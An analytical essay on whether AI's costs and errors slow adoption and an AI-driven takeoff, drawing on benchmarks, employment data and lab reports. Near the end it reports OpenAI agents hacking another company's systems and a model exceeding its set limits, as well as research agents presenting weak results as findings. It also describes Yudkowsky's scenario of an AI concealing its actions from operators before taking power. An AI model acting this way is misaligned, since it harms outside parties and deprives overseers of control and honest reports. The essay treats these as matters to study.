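*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) attributes the gains from automation mainly to moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. It estimates that, at the level of single tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. In its fastest scenario, economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's case sensible but predicts growth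 of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the expectation that automation will come sooner. The weak-link model can't settle this disagreement because it describes how a remaining human step affects output but not how long people will keep doing that step.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) instead model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

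Suppose someone spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the value of the output is the four qualities multiplied together. A machine takes over one task and does it as well as the person did. The person now has 13.3 hours for each of the other three, which raises the quality of each by a third and the value of the output by a factor of 2.4. If the person had used the spare time to produce more at the old quality, output would have risen by only a third.

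Once machines do three of the tasks, the person can spend all 40 hours on the fourth and do it four times as well as before. A machine would have to do the fourth task that well to produce output of the same value, although an employer might accept lower quality to save the wage. The worker's pay can therefore rise while machines take over most of the job.

Jones's weak links limit output because people get little better at them, whereas Gans and Goldfarb expect people to improve at the tasks AI leaves to them. They infer that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many workers will lose their jobs. But their model allows for sudden change. Automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so an employer may automate several at once even though the machines have improved gradually. If they are right, a few years of stable employment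 are weak evidence that replacement will stay slow.

How much of a job AI does also depends on the order of the tasks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI tends to do runs of neighbouring steps, and that it does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. Suppose AI can do five of a job's ten steps. The worker hands over work and checks the result once if those five are consecutive, but five times if they alternate with human steps.

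### Freelance projects

Freelance work should be easy for AI to take over, since a client can stop ordering it without dismissing anyone. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 real projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis, mostly from experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633.

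In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, each agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The paper reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

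| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update published in mid-2026. The best rate had risen about sixfold in less than a year. With 240 projects, chance could move the top figure by nearly five percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the rise. Better equipment may explain part of it. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until the work passed or the money ran out.

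Poor work was the main limit. At launch, Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6% of failed projects and incomplete work in 35.7%, and some projects failed in several ways. GPT-5.5 once used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture should have shown was crude and misshapen.

By the break-even formula, a 15.8% chance of success on a $200 project is worth about $32, which has to cover both running the agent and checking its work. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. It doesn't report average spending, but a run that used the whole budget would cost more than the attempt was worth, even on a $633 project. An employer could do better by choosing projects that suit the agent. At launch, the successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

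The benchmark also shows a risk in using AI to check AI work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects it accepted were ones the humans had rejected. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which makes it more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether an agent's work is ready to send to a client.

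The agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased, whereas in METR's software tasks success rates fell with task length. Agents could finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. A time horizon measured on code is therefore a poor guide to when AI will replace a designer or an architect.

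The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, physical labour, or results that take a long time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, like those in GDPval. Even a very high score wouldn't mean that agents could do all the work of a profession.

The automation rate can also understate the threat to freelancers, because clients may accept work from a chatbot that is worse than a professional's if it is free. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Upwork's managers said AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less in the first quarter of 2026. These are jobs such as translating an ordinary document or designing a poster, which clients now do with a chatbot instead of posting an order.

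Huxiu also cites counts by the data firm Vollna. In 2025, postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell 29.3%, while the whole market fell 19.1%. Something other than AI may have caused part of the general decline, so the difference between the two figures is better evidence of AI's effect than the 29.3% alone. However, beginners may suffer more in any downturn.

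A larger study, by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, found a smaller effect. It followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Education, work history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. Clients seem to care less about a freelancer's expertise when a chatbot supplies some of it, so freelancers can lose income even when AI doesn't take their work.

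AI has also created some freelance work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Huxiu reports that the number of generative AI contracts on Upwork rose 90% in a year while average earnings per contract fell 13%. Both findings can be true, since an AI project may be larger than other projects and still pay less than a similar AI project did a year earlier.

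For small jobs like these, running costs and integration were hardly a barrier, because the client already had a chatbot and had no other systems to connect it to. Errors mattered less than in the benchmark because the client could judge whether the result was good enough.

### More code, but few more finished programs

Programmers adopted agents early and use them heavily. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted about 1.1 million public files named AGENTS.md on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. These files hold instructions for coding agents. The paper also found a rise in new software packages, but could not establish how much of the new software was usable or whether agents had caused the increase.

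Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effect of AI tools from the first line of code to the published program. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, including Microsoft's records of who used which tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next.

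| Stage of production | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish software themselves, as Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains.

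Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25. In the two-input formula above, multiplying AI's work by 2.8 at that elasticity raises output by 24%, close to the maximum of 26%. Making the agents ten times as productive would add almost nothing to that gain. If the firm multiplied AI's work by 2.8 and also doubled the human effort in the later stages, output would rise by 127%. Demirer similarly suggests that firms make coding teams smaller and move people to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

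The limit here was human work after the coding, not the price of tokens. Errors contributed to this limit, because much of that work is reviewing what the agents wrote. The software company that He and colleagues studied got past the limit by letting more pull requests through without human review.

The fall from 17.3 to 1.3 probably exaggerates the bottleneck. Agents may write longer code than people do for the same purpose, so the increase in lines may overstate the increase in work. Developers may also adopt an agent just as they begin a busy period. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and found no such jump when people adopted non-AI coding tools, which makes the busy-period explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

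People don't necessarily use the extra programs either. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also don't cover software that companies write for their own use, where agents could be saving a great deal of labour.

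Other studies also find uneven gains. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) separated software projects by whether they had used AI tools before adopting agents. Monthly commits rose 36% in projects that had not used AI tools before and only 3% in projects that had, and the 3% rise could be due to chance. Code became more complex in both groups, by 35% and 43%, so people may have to do more maintenance later. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study of 160,000 developers which estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised the quarterly output of code by only 3.6%.

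### Company surveys

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found a similar gap between individual work and company results. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive. But ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports that only 37% said AI had affected their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. The figure was 39% in the previous year's survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025).

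Agents were spreading, though mostly in large companies. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. Across all respondents, the shares for any single kind of work were much smaller, at 12% in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

The survey doesn't measure how much labour AI replaced. Respondents judged their own productivity, which people often misjudge. The earnings question also doesn't distinguish small effects from large ones, so the total effect could have grown while the share reporting an effect stayed flat. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that several companies said operating costs were limiting their use of AI. This is consistent with the overspent budgets at Uber and Microsoft, but neither those cases nor these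 reports show that agents cost more than people.

The US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses covers far more small firms. In figures available by August 2026, the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of US firms would be using AI in a little under five years. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot and an insurer that has automated its claims department each count as one user, so the survey measures how widely AI has spread but provides little information about how much work firms use it for. Nor can it be used to tell whether cost, error or lack of interest deterred the other 78%.

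### Young workers

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) measures employment directly, using records from firms whose payrolls ADP handles. It found that employment trends in occupations exposed to AI had differed only modestly from trends in other occupations since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the most and least exposed occupations had clearly diverged.

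In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimate that employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. The effect on total employment is small. Workers of that age made up 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, so even if all of them had held highly exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall would equal only 1.4% of the sample.

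Remote work, rather than AI, could explain a fall in employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. People can do many of these jobs from home. Beginners are hard to train at a distance, and a firm that no longer needs its staff in the office may hire experienced people elsewhere instead.

Two findings count against remote work as the only cause. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, found a similar pattern after leaving out jobs that people can do remotely. The lab's June update also found that employment trends across occupations were related to AI use that automates work, but not to use that helps a person do it. Remote work alone would not obviously explain that difference. Still, both findings are correlations, and occupations where people automate tasks may have been shrinking for other reasons.

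A gap like this can open without any dismissals if firms stop replacing beginners who leave. But employers also announced more than 100,000 job cuts that they attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. This is a small share of all job losses, since US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count misses AI-related cuts at firms that don't mention AI, and it includes any cuts that firms blame on AI but would have made anyway.

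### Klarna's partial reversal

The Swedish payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with AI and then brought some people back. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as well as people did, and cut the average enquiry from 11 minutes to less than two.

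In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept its AI assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the company resumed recruiting.

By Klarna's own account, then, the limit was quality rather than running cost. The company has not published figures on what went wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether the assistant gave wrong answers or just annoyed people with unusual problems. Satisfaction scores from the assistant's first month had shown no problem, but a survey at the end of a chat may miss failures that appear only later, when a customer gives up or leaves.

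### Revenue growth and the port of Bun

Spending on AI suggests much faster change than the employment figures do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the leading AI companies' revenue growth in 2025 as historically fast, and that growth continued in 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion, compared with a little over $20 billion in 2025. Customers would probably not increase their spending so quickly if they got nothing for it.

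However, revenue is a poor measure of replaced labour. On METR's software tasks, successful agents cost about 3% as much as people. If all $135 billion had bought work at that rate, it would have replaced about $4.5 trillion of human work a year, roughly a third of all US wages. A loss of that size would be visible in payroll data, even allowing for customers abroad. Much of the money must therefore pay for work nobody would have hired a person to do, help for people who keep their jobs, or failed attempts. Some also comes from individuals who use chatbots at home.

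In one case, AI agents ported Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Porting moves a program to a new language or platform without changing what it does. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, so an engineer porting 500 lines a day would have needed more than four years of full-time work.

The agents processed about 48,700 lines a day. To read that much in eight hours, the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute without a break, so they can't have carefully reviewed every line. This is less risky in a port than in most software projects because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Tests can run both and compare the results, so checking takes little work.

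Neither cost nor error prevented the agents from doing almost all of the work in this case. But Anthropic owns Bun and doesn't pay the public price for its own models, so another company might have faced a much larger bill. Bun's engineers also knew the code well and didn't need an outside client's approval. It is unclear whether the agents replaced anyone, because if the port had cost four years of an engineer's pay, a company might have left the program as it was.

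## Would costly, error-prone AI slow a takeoff that starts inside AI laboratories?

According to Premise 4, takeoff is slow if AI replaces people slowly. The record of AI adoption in offices, software firms and taxis is not enough to establish whether this is true, because a takeoff could begin among the few thousand people who build AI systems. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay such a takeoff only if AI companies need something from the rest of the economy, such as revenue, or if the same costs and errors hold back their own research.

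### Abilities and economic effects

Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff, and his full *Takeoff speeds report* gives examples of how either could be faster than the other. AI's abilities could grow quickly while regulation and safety concerns keep advanced systems out of the economy. If those obstacles disappeared over many decades, the economic effects would grow slowly. But delays to adoption could also get shorter as AI improves, making the economic effects grow faster than the abilities. In the extreme case, AI has almost no economic effect until a system with goals its makers didn't intend suddenly takes power.

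Davidson measures how quickly AI's abilities grow by the time it takes to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by what people earned for it in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of it. "Readily" means that employers would profit from automating the work and could do so within a year. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, his best guess is that a system able to do all of this work takes 10,000 times as much effective computing to train as one able to do 20%. Effective computing is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

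If effective computing grows about threefold a year, crossing that gap takes about eight years. Davidson gets this growth rate from human investment alone and describes the result as roughly the speed of takeoff if people used the new systems only for demonstrations. When he models human investment in more detail, the estimate rises to about 12 years. When he also lets AI do part of the work in software research, hardware research and the wider economy, it falls to about five. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the median is about three years, with a tenth of the simulations taking less than ten months and a tenth taking more than 12 years.

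These figures allow a rough test of premise 4. If cost and error kept AI out of every workplace, including the laboratories, takeoff in Davidson's best-guess scenario would last about 12 years instead of five. If they kept it out of every workplace except the laboratories, takeoff would last somewhere between five and 12 years.

The model leaves out the delay between building a system and using it, so it is of little use for predicting how quickly the economy would change. Davidson expects AI's abilities to cross the gap in about three years but its use across the economy to take about ten, if the systems do what their makers intend. He expects shorter delays in AI research, where there is less regulation and companies have more to gain.

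The model also mostly leaves out price. Davidson reasons that enough computing to match a brain already costs about $10 an hour, so a system that can do a task will soon do it more cheaply than a person. In a footnote, he allows that the first such systems may be very expensive and suggests that it would then make more sense to track when automating a task becomes profitable. Automation may become profitable much earlier for an AI company than for an insurance office.

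### Why a laboratory can use what an office can't

AI companies can pay prices that would deter almost any other employer. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. If it spent a tenth of that on running agents for its own research, that would be $4 billion a year. The tenth is an assumption, because AI companies don't publish the figure.

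| Cost of an hour's worth of human work | Person-years of work bought each year |
|---|---|
| $50 | 40,000 |
| $500 | 4,000 |
| $5,000 | 400 |
| $1 million | 2 |

The table counts 2,000 hours as a person-year. At $500 an hour, an agent would cost about four times as much as the software engineer in Ord's comparison, and few offices would use it. Anthropic would still get the work of 4,000 people, or about 1,300 if two attempts in three failed. At Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's price of $1 million an hour, it would get the work of two people. Premise 1 can therefore slow a laboratory, but only if the price is far higher than the one at which offices would keep employing people instead.

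One good research result can also pay for many failed attempts. A change that made all of Anthropic's computing 1% more efficient would save about $400 million a year. If the company could easily tell a good result from a bad one, it would be worth spending up to $4 million on an attempt with a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding such a change.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median user of agents in the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and a user at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. At that rate, the median user would exceed in four days the $2,000 that each of the Microsoft division's engineers reportedly used in a month. OpenAI runs its own models, so its real cost is probably below the public price.

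Many steps in AI research also have quick, automatic checks. Anthropic gives each new model code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness tests. A failed attempt wastes some computing but no reviewer's time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which agents beat human experts at this kind of work, including one on improving models at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

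A laboratory can do research without customers, but it may need their revenue to fund that research. Epoch AI cites a projection from December 2025 that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation. That revenue would have covered a little under half of its costs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest laboratories are planning infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits and perhaps beyond what they can raise on their own. It concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

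Investors fund AI research because they expect customers later, so several years of poor sales could still slow research by cutting off the money for chips. Premise 4 would then be right for a reason unrelated to how well agents do research. But sales can grow quickly while few people lose their jobs, as they did in 2026, so funding need not slow just because AI replaces workers slowly.

### What can still slow the research

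AI agents and experiments compete for the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models.

Suppose an agent uses $1,000 of computing to develop an idea, and the experiment to test it costs $10,000. If the agent became free, the laboratory could test only 10% more ideas on the same budget. If the agent became ten times as expensive, the cost of each idea would rise from $11,000 to $20,000, and the laboratory could test 45% fewer. When experiments take most of the budget, making agents cheaper or moderately more expensive doesn't change the speed of research much.

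Better agents might change this by choosing experiments from which a laboratory learns more. One of the main open questions about a takeoff that starts in a laboratory is how far good thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt to measure this from past changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing, but the findings were inconclusive.

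Some research is also slow to check. A developer can time a piece of code in minutes, but may need an expensive training run to find out whether a new architecture (the basic design of a model) is better than the old one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with tasks such as making inference efficient than with designing architectures.

If AI improves only the parts of the work that are easy to check, progress may speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. For example, if two processes each use half of the computing and AI can improve only one of them, it can't cut the total by more than half. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

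People's attention is limited too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human code review became the constraint.

### How much AI research do agents do?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. For more than 90% of the work, it either led or did large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area.

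Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* It used its own models to rate the work, and they may overrate work that looks finished. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged this risk and the lack of any standard method. Generous ratings could more easily explain the index's level than the size of its rise, unless the models used for rating also changed.

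The effect on speed is smaller. In an August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The index is consistent with this. If AI did 26% of the work without taking up anyone's time and had no effect on the rest, projects would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to save half of the researchers' time.

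The number of agents is much larger than that effect would suggest. About 30,000 were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Over a year, that many agents would work about 263 million hours, which is about as many as 130,000 full-time employees work. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a researcher's, and nothing else limited progress, the speed of research would surely have more than doubled.

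OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects research progress to lag behind figures like these, because the steps that agents do worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

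Both companies have reasons to publish impressive numbers, and staff are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also criticises the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

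Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on entire research projects. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for chips. Those researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

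The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then tested them on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up. They presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

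Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so cost was not the obstacle. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Retries and checks make an unreliable system dependable only if a new attempt has a reasonable chance of success, but these agents kept revising the same weak study.

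Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, and found nearly all the same failures. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the result may be out of date. The result also covers only whole projects, and a laboratory can benefit greatly from agents that do the engineering while people choose the questions.

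### Can the improvement sustain itself?

A takeoff inside a laboratory depends on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor without help, and says AI has not reached that point and may never do so. But the loop can speed up progress long before then, and full automation would not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating.

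Cunningham and colleagues work out the condition for that. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Progress in A keeps accelerating, with the number of researchers and chips held constant, if

a + bc > 1

Here a is the elasticity of new improvements to past improvements, b is the elasticity of new improvements to the ability of AI models, and c is the elasticity of that ability to A. In most industries that economists have studied, a is well below 1 because the easy discoveries come first.

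Suppose a is 0.5. If bc is 0.3, the total is 0.8, and each doubling of A multiplies yearly improvement by 1.74. Because A itself has doubled, its percentage growth rate falls by about 13% each time. If bc is 0.6, the total is 1.1, and each doubling multiplies yearly improvement by 2.14, so the percentage growth rate rises by about 7%. A modest change in how much AI helps with research can therefore determine whether percentage growth speeds up or slows down.

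Cunningham and colleagues compare the condition with real data by measuring ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% would multiply productivity by 2.4, compared with about four for gains of 15%.

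By this estimate, the loop was not yet strong enough in September 2026, but ample evidence showed it was getting stronger. The calculation is rough, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It depends partly on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates that cover all stages of training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Outsiders also have no figures for how much computing power laboratories use to run agents for research.

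Takeoff could still be fast below the threshold, because the threshold assumes constant numbers of researchers and chips. Leading laboratories have recently doubled or tripled their staff each year, and the world's supply of AI chips has more than tripled. With that much growth from outside the loop, progress can be very fast even if it would slow down without new staff and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the skills AI needs to improve algorithms from the broader skills that matter in the economy. Only the narrow skills feed back into research. An AI system might become superhuman at well-defined optimisation, where computers can practise and check their own results, and still make too many mistakes for law or nursing. Research in laboratories would then speed up, but few employers would notice. That would not be a full takeoff unless the gains spread to other skills, which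 Cunningham and colleagues consider possible. In this scenario, continuing errors in office work would be evidence that AI was still some way from surpassing people in general ability.

### When errors stop the research itself

An agent that acts outside its instructions can interrupt AI development as well as waste money. Ghaffary recounts in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in July 2026 OpenAI discovered its agents had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it further restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

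Researchers responded by shifting most of the affected computing to other models. In the week after the August restrictions, OpenAI's reinforcement-learning work used 59% less computing on Astra-class models and 17% more on other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions slowed work on the most capable model much more than they slowed research as a whole.

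In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents took unauthorised actions, and Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a new version. The launch date doesn't show how much research the company lost, because OpenAI may have done much of the work on the new model before the pause.

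These episodes support premise 4 for a reason the original argument does not mention. Errors slowed a laboratory because they were dangerous, even though the systems were still cheap and useful enough for research. The delay also depended on OpenAI's decision to stop, which a competitor with less caution or a less visible accident might not have made. By mid-September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development, according to Ghaffary, while President Trump rejected new rules. If companies pause only one at a time and for a few weeks, errors will add weeks or months to a takeoff rather than years.

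### Could slow adoption make the change more abrupt?

Errors might even make the economic part of a takeoff faster. If employers won't use AI until it makes very few mistakes, and laboratories keep improving it in the meantime, many uses could become practical in quick succession.

Suppose a job consists of six tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour, two hours, four hours and eight hours. Agents are reliable enough for the shortest task today, and every four months they become reliable enough for the next one. An employer who can divide the job hands over the tasks gradually, while one who can't keeps the worker for 20 months and then no longer needs them. If most employers can't divide jobs this way, employment figures will hardly move while AI learns to do the work, and will then change suddenly.

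Laboratories could make the jump larger by delaying the release of their systems. Davidson suggests that a company that can automate its own research may prefer to use its best systems to build better ones, and sell its systems only when that process slows. Customers who had known only mediocre agents would then suddenly be offered far more capable ones. Very capable systems might also help their owners overcome the remaining barriers, for example by making a persuasive case to regulators.

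Jobs probably differ enough in the reliability they require to spread replacement over several years, although the threshold argument assumes that many need similar levels. Employers can also divide many jobs and give AI only some of the tasks. An abrupt change is more likely in work regulated by a single authority. If a regulator lets AI read scans without a doctor, every hospital in the country can start in the same month.

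Yudkowsky applies a similar argument to AI's abilities. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he gives further examples of early versions that had most of their successors' technology but little of their effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, a reactor existed that almost did, and earlier experiments had produced little useful power. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was good enough to begin replacing other methods of determining them, which the first AlphaFold had not done.

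In his most troubling example, an AI system that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have a reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. If it could hide everything, it would lose that reason. A small improvement could therefore turn apparently safe behaviour into a disaster, and data on prices, error rates or jobs would give no warning. The example shows that such a jump is possible, but not that it is likely.

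One way to test Yudkowsky's view against Christiano's is to look at how much AI earns before growth becomes explosive. If takeoff is slow, as Christiano expects, general AI systems should by then be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky's faster takeoff implies a smaller figure, though supporters of his view seldom give one.

Suppose a fast takeoff is equally likely to begin in each tenfold range of AI revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, about $135 billion a year according to the reports from August and September 2026, is more than two-thirds of the way through those ranges. Someone who started with even odds between a fast and a slow takeoff should now think a slow one is about three times as likely.

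The result depends heavily on the assumed range. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can also object that the theory doesn't predict how much weaker systems will earn. People spend perhaps $60 billion a year on translation, so it was clear long ago that quite limited AI could earn billions. This objection gets weaker as revenue grows, because a fast takeoff requires that weaker systems don't transform the world first. But $135 billion is a little over 1% of $10 trillion, so a takeoff could still begin while AI earns far less than Christiano's view requires, especially if cost and error keep early systems from selling widely.
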